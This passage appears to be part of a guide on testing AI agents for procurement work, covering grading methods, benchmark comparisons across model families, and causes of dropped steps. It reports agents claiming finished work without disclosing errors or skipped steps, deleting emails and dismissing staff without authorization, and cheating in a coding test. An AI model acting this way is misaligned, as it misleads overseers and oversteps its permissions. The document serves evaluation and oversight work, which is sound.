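ThinkingBox grades 477 of its 507 tasks only on the records, so an agent that makes the right change but tells the customer something false still passes. Like HANDBOOK.md, it can also miss skipped checks. For the supplier job, the tester can catch more of these by including the phone log in the final state.

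Checks on the final result can fail good work too. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The verdict was wrong for 15.3% of them. In 10.7% of the runs the checker had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task was broken, so it is worth reading a few failed runs before blaming the model.

### Reports that the work is done

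The strongest agents now make few mistakes in ordinary office work, but they rarely report the ones they make. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test with 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw the programs only as screenshots and worked by clicking and typing. Code then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line.

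The prompt told agents to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 attempts where an agent finished but lost points (87%), it reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The percentage covers only attempts that contained an error, so it isn't the share of all reports that are false.

Few of these reports are likely to be attempts to hide skipped work. Artificial Analysis examined seven models' errors and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. An agent that reads 1,485 as 1,435 and types it into a spreadsheet has no evidence of the error. This may also explain why the rate is so much higher than in the failed customer-service runs that Advani examined, where agents claimed success in 36% of runs. When an agent can't give a customer what they asked for, the conversation usually contains evidence of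 the failure.

A tester can catch some false reports by comparing them with the agent's trace. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents claimed to have reviewed files that their traces showed they had never opened. Traces also contradict many of the false reports in HANDBOOK.md. This comparison won't expose a misread number, because the trace contains the same wrong number as the report. To find that error, the tester has to compare the saved file with the original source.

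Asking an agent to try again doesn't reliably help either. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

### The order in which to inspect a run

It makes sense to start with the evidence that is cheapest to check and hardest for the agent to get wrong by mistake, and to leave the agent's own account until last:

1. **Compare the final state with the expected one.** Code can do this for every run, including a search for changes that nobody requested.
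2. **Check the trace for each required step.** This should also be code where possible, and it should look at the details and result of each call as well as its name. Runs that passed the first check need this one too.
3. **Find out why a step is missing.** The tester reads the part of the trace where the step belonged, to see whether the step applied, whether someone with authority waived it, whether the tool worked and whether the agent had a turn left.
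4. **Give the remaining questions to an LLM judge.** It should get one requirement at a time, and a person should review its flags along with a sample of what it passed.
5. **Read the agent's report.** By now the tester knows what happened and can record whether the agent disclosed it.

In the Alder Paper run, the supplier's record passes the first check, but the second check turns up no phone call. The order of steps, the working phone service and the lack of any waiver establish that the agent could and should have called. The agent's report doesn't mention the call, so this is an undisclosed dropped step. For the second supplier, the first check reveals an empty bank field, and the trace shows why it is empty.

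The purchasing department can run the first two checks on every supplier, but it can't read every trace. It should read the traces of all failed runs and a random sample of those that passed. If it reads the traces of 60 passing runs and finds no hidden omission, up to about 5% of the passing runs could still contain one.

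## Comparing model families fairly

A purchasing department that knows how to test a model still has to choose which models to test. Most models belong to a family, a line that one company sells under one name, such as Claude or Gemini. Published results can narrow the choice to a few candidates, but they go out of date within weeks, and a family that leads on one kind of work may be far behind on another.

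### Standings in November 2026

Surge AI keeps leaderboards for HANDBOOK.md, its test of long office jobs under company rules, and ComplexConstraints, its test of single replies to prompts with interlocking requirements. This table compares each family's best strict pass rate in late November with its best in the middle of the year:

| Family | HANDBOOK.md, July | HANDBOOK.md, November | ComplexConstraints, June | ComplexConstraints, November |
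|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 36.2% (Fable 5) | 52.3% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 34.9% (Opus 4.8) | 67.2% (Sonnet 5.5, 11 November) |
| GPT | 23.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | – | 38.7% (GPT-5.5) | 70.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Gemini | 11.2% (3.5 Flash) | 52.3% (4 Neon) | 40.4% (3.1 Pro) | 73.7% (4 Hydrogen) |
| Grok | 15.8% (4.5) | 44.0% (4.7, 11 November) | – | – |
| Best open-weight model | 12.7% (GLM 5.2) | – | 26.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | – |

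A dash means that no score is available. In November, Surge AI showed only the top six configurations on these two leaderboards, and the two scores marked 11 November had dropped off by the end of the month. On 11 November, GPT-6 Astra ranked first on ComplexConstraints, but no GPT model was in the top six on HANDBOOK.md, where sixth place scored 33.9%. Any GPT model that Surge AI had tested on HANDBOOK.md by then therefore scored no higher than 33.9%.

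Gemini 3.1 Pro led on ComplexConstraints in June, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in September, GPT-6 Astra in early November and Gemini 4 Hydrogen by the end of that month. On HANDBOOK.md, a Claude model led or shared the lead each time, but Gemini's best score rose from 11.2% to 52.3% in about four months, and by November it shared the lead. A company that rejected Gemini in July for failing to follow handbooks would have had reason to reconsider by then.

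The same model can also score differently at different times. On Surge AI's chart-reading test, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 66.3% to 89.6% between the two November lists, and GPT-6 Astra went from 71.0% to 88.6%, both at the same effort setting. Surge AI must have changed the test or its grading. Scores on HANDBOOK.md and ComplexConstraints stayed the same for every model that appears on both lists, so it is probably safe to mix scores from both dates in the table.

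### Different work, different winner

Surge AI's other leaderboards have different winners. On legal work, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 41.4%, far ahead of the best Claude model (26.8%) and the best Gemini model (26.2%). On a test of judgment in software engineering, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 52.2%, while the best GPT and Gemini models tie at 38.3%. Gemini 4 Neon leads in finance with 50.5%, while Grok 4.7 scores 26.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, scores 17.0%.

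Models in the same family can also perform very differently, so a name like "Gemini 4" is too vague for a purchase decision. Gemini 4 Hydrogen leads ComplexConstraints, but Gemini 4 Neon outscores it on legal work (26.2% to 9.7%) and healthcare administration (47.2% to 24.0%).

The sharpest contrast comes from IFBench, the benchmark built on Pyatkin and colleagues' 58 requirement types. Its requirements are short and exact, for example that a keyword must appear at a certain position or that all sentences must have the same length. Ai2 (2026), the nonprofit institute that released the benchmark, published scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had measured by May. Four of those models also took HANDBOOK.md a few weeks later:

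| Model | IFBench | HANDBOOK.md (best setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% to 59% | 10.4% |

Grok 4.3 scored near the top on one test of following instructions and near the bottom on the other. Four models are too few to establish a general relation between the tests, but they are enough to show that IFBench scores can't be relied on to predict which models will follow a handbook.

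When Ai2 also asked why progress on IFBench is so uneven, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis gave two reasons. First, developers put most of their later training into coding and tool use because gains there carry over to many other tasks, but this training rarely improves precise instruction following. Second, the benchmark covers so many kinds of requirement that a developer can't raise its score much with one narrow training recipe. Both reasons plausibly explain slow progress, but they don't explain why the Claude models scored about 20 points below Gemini and GPT, since all three companies train heavily on coding.

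The top of the IFBench list had hardly changed by late November. According to Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, Grok 4.3 led with 83.3% at medium effort, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The best ComplexConstraints score had almost doubled over a similar period. IFBench's top scores may have changed so little because few of the newest models have been tested on it. Artificial Analysis has dropped it from its main index, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes as nine tests weighted towards agents, coding and science.

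### A better overall score with more broken formats

Even on a single set of prompts, the winner can depend on which failures are counted. Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark* compared GPT-5.2 at high effort with Gemini 3 Pro on 278 prompts. Three people scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the majority determined the final score. GPT-5.2 got full marks for meeting the requirements on 70.9% of prompts, and Gemini on 59.4%. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 11.5 points with this many prompts.

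By requirement type, the results look different:

| Failure rate | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Any output format | 16.6% | 7.7% |
| Tables | 42.6% | 10.6% |
| Number of sentences | 40% | 28% |
| Number of words (within 5%) | 18.8% | 27.4% |
| Forbidden words | 14.6% | 25% |
| A keyword used an exact number of times | 16.9% | 24.7% |
| A keyword mentioned at all | 12.5% | 10.5% |

If other software reads the model's output, a malformed table can stop the whole job, so Gemini would have been the safer choice despite its lower total. If the department mainly needs emails that leave certain things out, GPT-5.2 looks better. The rates for individual types are based on few cases. For instance, the two table figures correspond to 20 and 5 failures out of 47.

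GPT-5.2 also gave more very bad replies, scoring 1 or 2 on 6.1% of prompts, compared with 1.1% for Gemini. When Gemini missed full marks, it usually scored 4.

Deccan AI puts most weight on prompts that contradict themselves, which it argues are the closest to real use. The right response to these prompts is to point out the conflict. GPT-5.2 got full marks on 70.5% of them and Gemini on 44.8%. Gemini often lost marks because it tried to satisfy both sides without mentioning the problem. Real prompts do contain conflicts, but GPT-5.2's advantage matters little to a department that has already removed them from its instructions. For prompts that are difficult but possible, Deccan AI gives Gemini's rate as 78.6% in one place and 67.3% in another. GPT-5.2 scored about 70%, so it isn't clear which model did better.

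### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between families is only as good as the conditions behind it. A buyer should look for eight things:

1. Every model ran in the same harness.
2. The tester states the reasoning effort for each model.
3. The results name the exact model version and the date.
4. Each model attempted each task several times.
5. Every score has an interval around it.
6. The tester reports what a completed job costs.
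7. At least some of the test items are private.
8. The grader isn't related to one of the contestants.

HANDBOOK.md meets most of these conditions, but its scores have no intervals and its tasks have been public since June. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* include intervals. In October, on MultiChallenge, a test of whether models keep to earlier instructions and facts in a conversation, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 82.0%, plus or minus 4.2 points, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 78.7%, plus or minus 5.3. These intervals overlap, so GPT-6.1 Sol's lead is not clear, though it would look clear in a list without them.

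### Is a two-point lead real?

The missing intervals for HANDBOOK.md can be estimated. The three leading models each passed 136 of 260 runs (52.3%), and a model two percentage points behind would have passed about five fewer. The 260 runs provide less information than 260 independent runs would, because they cover only 65 tasks and failures cluster in particular ones. But some of the chance variation cancels out when comparing two models, because both attempt the same tasks.

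Let $p$ be the pass rate of two similar models, $T$ the number of tasks and $m$ the runs per task. Let $\rho$ measure how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result), and let $r$ be the correlation between the tasks that one model finds hard and those that the other finds hard. The standard error of the gap between the models is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{T}\left[\rho(1-r)+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]},$$

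and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Claude Opus 4.6's results on CAR-bench, where only about 13% of tasks had mixed results over three runs, imply a $\rho$ of roughly 0.7. Using that value for HANDBOOK.md is a guess, but a reasonable one:

| Assumption | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| All runs are independent ($\rho = 0$) | ±8.6 points |
| Runs of one task are alike, and the models struggle with unrelated tasks ($\rho = 0.7$, $r = 0$) | ±15.1 points |
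| Runs are alike, and the models partly struggle with the same tasks ($\rho = 0.7$, $r = 0.5$) | ±11.2 points |
| Runs are alike, and the models struggle with exactly the same tasks ($\rho = 0.7$, $r = 1$) | ±4.7 points |

A two-point gap is well inside the margin even in the most favourable case, so it is almost no evidence of which model is better. The same is true of the 2.5-point gap between the three leaders and Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores 49.8%. Grok 4.7 trails the leaders by 8.3 points, which suggests that it is worse but is not conclusive.

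More runs per task would barely shrink the margin. In the third case, even unlimited runs would reduce it only from 11.2 to 10.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 65 tasks. Reducing it to two points would take about 2,000 tasks. Anyone with the results for each task could calculate the margin directly from the 65 differences between two models, without these assumptions. Panavas and colleagues released the tasks and the harness, so a buyer can do this for the price of the runs.

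### Harness and effort

Testers disagree about how much the harness matters. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved either model's pass rate by at most eight points, and all but the largest difference could have been chance. The tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Scale Labs found a similarly small effect on a test of drug-discovery work, where GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7% in a simple open-source harness and 65.4% in OpenAI's own. But the agent's design made a large difference on SOP-Bench's aircraft inspections, so the department should test each model in the harness it will use.

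Reasoning effort is harder to equalize because each company has its own settings. On Surge AI's leaderboards, the Claude models run at "adaptive/max", most GPT models at "max", Gemini 4 Neon at "high" and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at "xhigh". These settings don't represent equal amounts of computation.

Testing model families under different settings can hide how good a family is. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of up to ten turns, with requirements introduced along the way. The Claude and Gemini models reasoned before they answered, but nearly all the open-weight models had reasoning switched off. In a separate experiment, switching reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% on the tasks with exact format requirements, a bigger change than most gaps between families. Even without reasoning, the best open-weight model, Qwen3.6 27B, matched Claude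 Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, so the main results probably understate what open-weight models can do.

### When a contestant does the grading

*ComplexIF* has two parts, and a different model family leads each. The first uses code to check exact format requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads this part, meeting all of the requirements in 48.4% of tasks. The second uses LLM judges to check requirements such as keeping a tone or writing for a certain audience. Claude Opus 4.6 leads this part with 76.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 72.9%.

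Gemini's lead is the more trustworthy of the two. Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the tasks in the second part, and the team kept a task only if Opus could satisfy every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. A task that Opus always fails therefore can't be in the test, while tasks that Gemini always fails can. Opus was also one of the three judges. The three scored the same replies as follows:

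| Judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 71.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 74.2% | 71.0% | 69.5% |

All three judges put Opus first, but its lead over Gemini is 6.0 points with Opus as judge and 1.6 with GPT-5.5. Only Opus, the Claude judge, places Sonnet 4.6 above Gemini. Opus judged most models leniently, so this isn't clear evidence of favouritism. Its scores were higher than GPT-5.5's by 8.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, Google's small open-weight model, and by 8.7 points for Opus itself. Still, Opus's scores alone would give a misleading impression of the gap between Opus and Gemini. Xu and colleagues found that the judges ranked all 14 models almost identically, so the choice of judge matters mainly when two models are close.

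Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, relied on a single judge that was also a contestant. They work at Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service agents. Their study gave 13 models 600 business questions, with background documents and detailed instructions for one of five roles, such as an IT support agent. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted how often the replies broke the instructions:

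| Model | Violations in 600 replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 660 |
| GPT-5 mini | 700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 756 |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,061 |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 |

The judge placed two competitors above itself, so any bias wasn't strong enough to give Claude first place. Bias could still have changed the order of the four models between 700 and 782. Claude also ran without its reasoning mode, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering. Tripathi and colleagues tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash both ways, and reasoning cut its violations by 9%. A similar cut would have put Claude level with GPT-5.

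The count also treats breaking a rule on tone the same as failing to pass a case to a human. It leaves out how many instructions applied to each reply, so it can't be converted into requirement-level accuracy. The most useful result is that, for a buyer, picking the right model within a family mattered much more than picking the family. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within 96 violations of each other, while the GPT models differ by up to 461 and the Gemini models by up to 574.

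### What a completed job costs

A cheaper model that fails more often can still be the better choice. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on its overall index at about 40% of the cost per task. When the scores differ as well, the buyer also needs to know what a failure costs. If a model costs $c$ per attempt and succeeds with probability $s$, and a person finishes each failed job for $H$, then the average cost of a completed job is

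$$c + (1-s)H.$$

*ITBench-AA* tests how well agents find the causes of computer-system failures. If we treat its scores as success rates, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds 47% of the time at $5.38 per task. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B, succeed 40% of the time at $1.23 and 37% of the time at $0.14. Including the cost of having a person finish failed tasks, Gemma is the cheapest choice if that work costs less than about $36 per failed task. GLM is the cheapest between $36 and $59, and Opus is the cheapest above that. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 30% at $2.23, is never the best choice in this group.

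The formula holds only if somebody notices each failure. Silent omissions add an expected loss and the cost of searching for them, which favours the more reliable model.

### Who runs the tests

Most of these testers have something to sell. Surge AI, for example, mainly sells training data. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates its annualized revenue at $1.2 billion in 2024, with growth coming mainly from about a dozen leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Surge AI's *Blog* describes work for several of them, including an instruction-following test built with Meta and a human baseline for a research project at Anthropic. Surge AI supplies most of the main developers being compared, so it has no obvious reason to favour one, but it does have a reason to publish tests that make every model appear to need expert training data.

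Surge AI also sells the kind of data that raises scores on its own tests. It trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples built like those in ComplexConstraints, and the share of criteria the model met on unseen prompts of that kind rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. The model's pass rate on MultiChallenge, which Surge AI didn't make, also rose, from 41.1% to 51.2%, so it learned something more general than one test. Still, a developer that buys such data could raise its model's score on this leaderboard faster than the model improves at following a customer's own instructions. The 75 test prompts and their criteria are also public, so a developer could train on them by accident or on purpose. There is no evidence that any developer has, but the rise from 40% to 74% in six months may exaggerate the real improvement.

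Private items reduce this risk. Scale Labs keeps some of its test sets private and lists a model only if its developer has not seen the prompts before. AutomationBench-AA, a private test from Artificial Analysis, has 657 jobs in simulated business software and gives no credit to a run that breaks a guardrail. That rule suits buyers worried about skipped approvals, but each model attempts each job only once.

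Scale has its own interests, since it sells training data and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. Meta's Muse models lead several of Scale's leaderboards, including those for finance, law and asking for missing information, but they are well behind the leaders on Surge AI's finance and law tests. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove bias, but a buyer shouldn't rely on Scale or Surge AI alone. Arize sells software for monitoring agents, and Deccan AI supplies training data and evaluations. *ComplexIF* comes mainly from universities, though one of its authors works at Google DeepMind. This connection matters little for Gemini's lead on the format requirements, because code graded them.

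### Which claims hold for a whole family

The best-supported claim is that open-weight models come close to the best commercial models on single replies but fall behind on long jobs. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were within two points of GPT-5.5 when Goldstein and colleagues attached requirements to sections of a document, and Qwen3.6 27B matched two Claude models in *ComplexIF*. On HANDBOOK.md, the best open-weight model scored about a third as high as the leader in July, and none made the top six in November. The gap is similar on Surge AI's finance, tax and healthcare tests. These results come from different testers and several generations of models.

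Claude has done well at following long sets of company rules across several versions, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2, but the evidence comes from one benchmark. In June, it beat GPT-5.5 on that benchmark by one run out of 260. The evidence that Claude is weak on exact formats is also limited. The weakness appears in IFBench and *ComplexIF*, but both use the same requirement types, and the Claude models in them date from spring 2026 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, had the highest pass rate of the models Eliav tested with ten rules.

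Other claims held for only one version or one test. Gemini had trouble with handbooks in July but no longer did by November. GPT-5.2 often broke table formats, but GPT-5.5 scored almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on IFBench. Grok 4.3 led IFBench but failed nearly every handbook task. A few months later, Grok 4.7 scored 44% on the same handbook tasks.

HANDBOOK.md is the closest of these tests to the real work of setting up suppliers. The department could shortlist Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, and add a GPT model and a cheap open-weight model in case they do better on its own procedure. If each model sets up the same 300 suppliers once and succeeds about 90% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between two models' success rates is at most about five percentage points. The department should keep the suppliers and the checks private, and rerun the test before switching to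 a new model version, even one in the same family.

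## Why steps are dropped, and what prevents it

A better model drops fewer steps, but even the best models of late 2026 fail many long jobs, so the purchasing department also has to prevent the omissions that remain. The remedy depends on the cause, which a trace often doesn't reveal. If the agent never phones the supplier, the trace has no entry for the call and may contain no reasoning about it. The surest way to find a cause is to change one thing, such as where the rule about the call appears, and run the same jobs again. Researchers have tested some of the causes below this way, while the others are explanations that fit the results.

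### Requirements that interfere with each other

A model can meet each of two requirements separately and still fail when given both. A tester can look for this interference by removing requirements one at a time and checking whether a failed requirement is then met. Anand and Chattaraj showed the effect in experiments with pairs of compatible requirements.

The first remedy is to remove real conflicts from the prompt. For steps that are still dropped, Anand and Chattaraj tried an "instruction compiler", a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that rewrites the list of requirements. It groups them by type, merges those that overlap, and adds a note about priority where two conflict. The new list ends with an instruction to verify every item. A company can reuse the list for later requests, so the rewriting costs almost nothing per reply.

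To find out what made the difference, they also tested a prompt padded to a greater length and one with the requirements merely reordered. With 20 requirements, the models met these shares of them:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 45% | 20% |
| Rewritten | 56% | 50% | 32% |
| Padded | 49% | 48% | 21% |
| Reordered | 50% | 46% | 21% |

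Across prompts with 8 to 20 requirements, rewriting raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's score fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Padding and reordering helped GPT-5-mini much less, so its gain came from the rewriting itself. A smaller test of nine models from three companies had the same pattern, with little or no gain for the largest model in each family.

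The compiler is therefore worth trying with a small, cheap model, but its benefit is modest. Anand and Chattaraj had predicted that it would recover at least half of the lost accuracy, but it didn't for any model. GPT-5-mini still missed two thirds of its 20 requirements. The priority notes also need a human check, because each one specifies which requirement the model should sacrifice, and the owner of the procedure should make that choice.

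### The agent loses track of what it has done

In a long job, the agent has to work out from its own history which steps are finished, which are waiting for something and which no longer apply. An agent that loses track may repeat a finished step or skip an unfinished one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested how best to give an agent this information. Each agent received a procurement plan, and a scripted user asked for the plan's steps over 44 turns, often out of order. The user cancelled one step midway and sometimes mentioned finished steps again. A conversation passed only if the agent carried out each due step exactly once and did nothing it shouldn't have.

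The agents got the state of the job in four ways. The table gives the share of conversations that passed with ten-step plans, from 128 conversations per figure:

| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| A direct instruction every turn, such as "already done" or "execute now" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
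| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses wrong actions | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Showing an agent a correct checklist didn't help much. In one conversation, Qwen3-235B wrote that a step was already marked as done on the checklist, then did the step again. When the agent kept its own list, 70% of conversations passed, compared with 55% when it was shown the correct one. The researchers suggest that writing the state down affects the agent's behavior more than reading it does. Telling an agent to keep a list takes one line in the prompt, but nothing checks the list, so the agent can still mark a step as done when it isn't.

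Most failures without a gate were repeated steps, not dropped ones. The user also asked for each step when it was due, whereas nobody reminds the agent in the supplier job to make the phone call. The experiment shows that agents lose track and that stronger control helps, but it gives weaker evidence of how often they forget a step that nobody mentions.

A gate can refuse an action but can't make the agent take one. Most of the errors that remained with the gate were omissions, and the software caused about half of these by wrongly marking a step as blocked. The software also has to recognize which step the user means. When another model reworded the requests, the software identified the correct step on about 97.6% of turns, which left roughly one mistake per 44-turn conversation. Success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. If the software mistakes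 a request for one about a finished step, it reports that the step is already done, and an agent that follows this information drops the step the user requested.

Enforcement can work worse than no help. In a test where the agent had to recognize from free text when it was time to act on an earlier intention, Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with only the conversation, 72% with a checklist and 55% with a gate that relied on software to interpret the text. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct. Software should therefore enforce only what it can establish from records, such as whether finance has approved an order.

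### Compaction removes the rule

After compaction, an agent loses any rule that the summary leaves out, unless something restores it. If the harness saves the summaries, a tester can easily check for this by searching them for the rule. Another sign is that the agent obeys a rule for hours and then suddenly breaks it.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Yue's explanation for the deleted emails. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions, with a rule not to act until told to. After 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the history into a summary, and the user then sent a message such as "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared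 with two of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the rule (8%).

When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions. Everything else was the same, so the missing rule caused many of the deletions. In those 13 sessions, the agent broke a rule it had just read. The experiment makes Yue's explanation more believable, though it can't establish what happened inside OpenClaw.

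How often summaries lose rules depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long histories, many of them stitched together from separate conversations on similar topics, and the summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average. That figure is probably too pessimistic for current products. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 requirements, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The losses were uneven:

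| What the user had specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What not to do or touch | 37% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops the rules about how to do it, because it can continue without them. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the figures. If it is right, a summary in the supplier job could drop a rule such as "don't enter bank details before the call", because that rule is about how to do the job.

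The losses also add up over a long run. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary lacked about one of the three on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Task scores barely changed for the two models that had the largest working memories and that Salle and colleagues could test well at different compaction settings. A company that checks only whether jobs get finished won't notice the loss. In these runs, however, the cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started.

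The remedy is to keep rules outside the history that the software summarizes. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rules into a separate list, which the software added to every summary. This list kept 90–95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that obeyed the rule rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%. Calling a rule important also helps, but in one setting it raised the share of rules kept only from 24% to 38%.

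Some products already reload certain instructions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent reloads its system prompt and the instruction file in the project's main folder after each compaction. Instruction files in subfolders and rules that apply only to certain files return only when the agent next opens a matching file. A rule that must always apply therefore belongs in the main instruction file, not just in the conversation.

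### A nearby request outweighs a standing rule

Sometimes an agent breaks a rule that is still in its context, as GPT-5.5 did in HANDBOOK.md when it carried out an unauthorized dismissal. The sign of this failure is a trace in which the agent reads or even quotes the rule before breaking it. The cause is only partly established. In Unfinished-Bench, agents broke a rule far more often when it was in a document than when the user stated it, but the user's version also identified the cases the rule covered, so the rule's location may not explain the whole difference.

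Repeating a rule does little to help an agent that already knows it. A gate checks the agent's request before a tool changes a record, so it doesn't depend on the agent following the rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four gates to the airline tasks in τ²-bench, whose tools carry out any properly formatted request even if the airline's policy forbids it. Each gate compares the request with the current database. One refuses cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, and another refuses changes to a record the agent hasn't read. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try something else.

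With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of 750 runs per condition confirmed the gain. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but with 250 runs per condition, the true gain could be between almost zero and 21 percentage points.

Gates need testing too. The cancellation gate was correct all 161 times it blocked a request and produced almost all of the gain, while another gate was correct only 5% of the time. Gates added little in a retail setting, where the tools already blocked forbidden changes. If the purchasing department can change its supplier database, the simplest gate is to have the database reject unapproved records.

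Most of these gates stop forbidden actions. A gate prevents a dropped step only if it makes a later action wait for that step, as the gate on unread records does. For example, the accounting system could refuse to pay a supplier until the phone log contains a call. But nothing comes after the last steps of the supplier job, the email and the log entry, so they need a check before the run can end:

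```
before the run ends:
    owed = []
    if the phone log has no answered call: owed.add("phone the supplier")
    if the requester has no email:         owed.add("email the requester")
    if the case log has no entry:          owed.add("log the case")
    if owed is empty:                      end the run
    else if this is the third attempt:     pass the case to a person
    else:                                  send owed to the agent and continue
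```

The in-car system in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* does something similar before each group of actions. It predicts the state of the car after the proposed actions and looks for rules that the new state would break. It then removes any required actions the agent has already taken or proposed, and returns the rest in a form ready to run, so the agent only has to copy them.

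Some procedures consist largely of steps that no gate on tool calls can see. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, an agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on the phone, and verify that it worked. The customer makes the change, so there may be no tool call to block. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, addressed this with a second model that follows the procedure on a flowchart. After every customer message, this model finds the first unfinished step and tells the agent to do it. The software also stops the first change to a record that the flowchart doesn't yet allow. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 succeeded in all of four runs, with an earlier system that checks only changes to records for comparison:

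| Tasks | No help | Checks on changes only | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The large gain is in telecom, where about half of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with about 4% or 5% in the other two areas. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, writing the flowchart into the agent's prompt raised the score only from 25% to 32.5%, while the full system reached 67.5%. On 40 retail tasks, the flowchart alone lowered the score from 57.5% to 35%. Giving an agent a longer manual to prevent dropped steps may therefore make it perform worse.

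Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent followed the right procedure. Two of them separately listed the required steps and their order for the telecom tasks, then settled their differences. The agent reached the right result by the right procedure in 17.5% of runs without PolicyGuide and 56.2% with it. Even with PolicyGuide, about 44% of runs got the result, the procedure or both wrong.

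PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, so using it for 1,000 suppliers might cost around $400. After it blocks one unauthorized change, it blocks no more until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the warning can repeat the change and succeed. A rule that guards against fraud needs a check that blocks every unauthorized attempt.

### The model chooses the next step badly

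*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that letting the model decide what to do next and when to stop is a cause of dropped steps. Its example is an agent that has to fetch eight web pages, summarize each one and write a report. If the model chooses the next page, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop in ordinary code visits each page once, and the program can call the model only to write the summaries.

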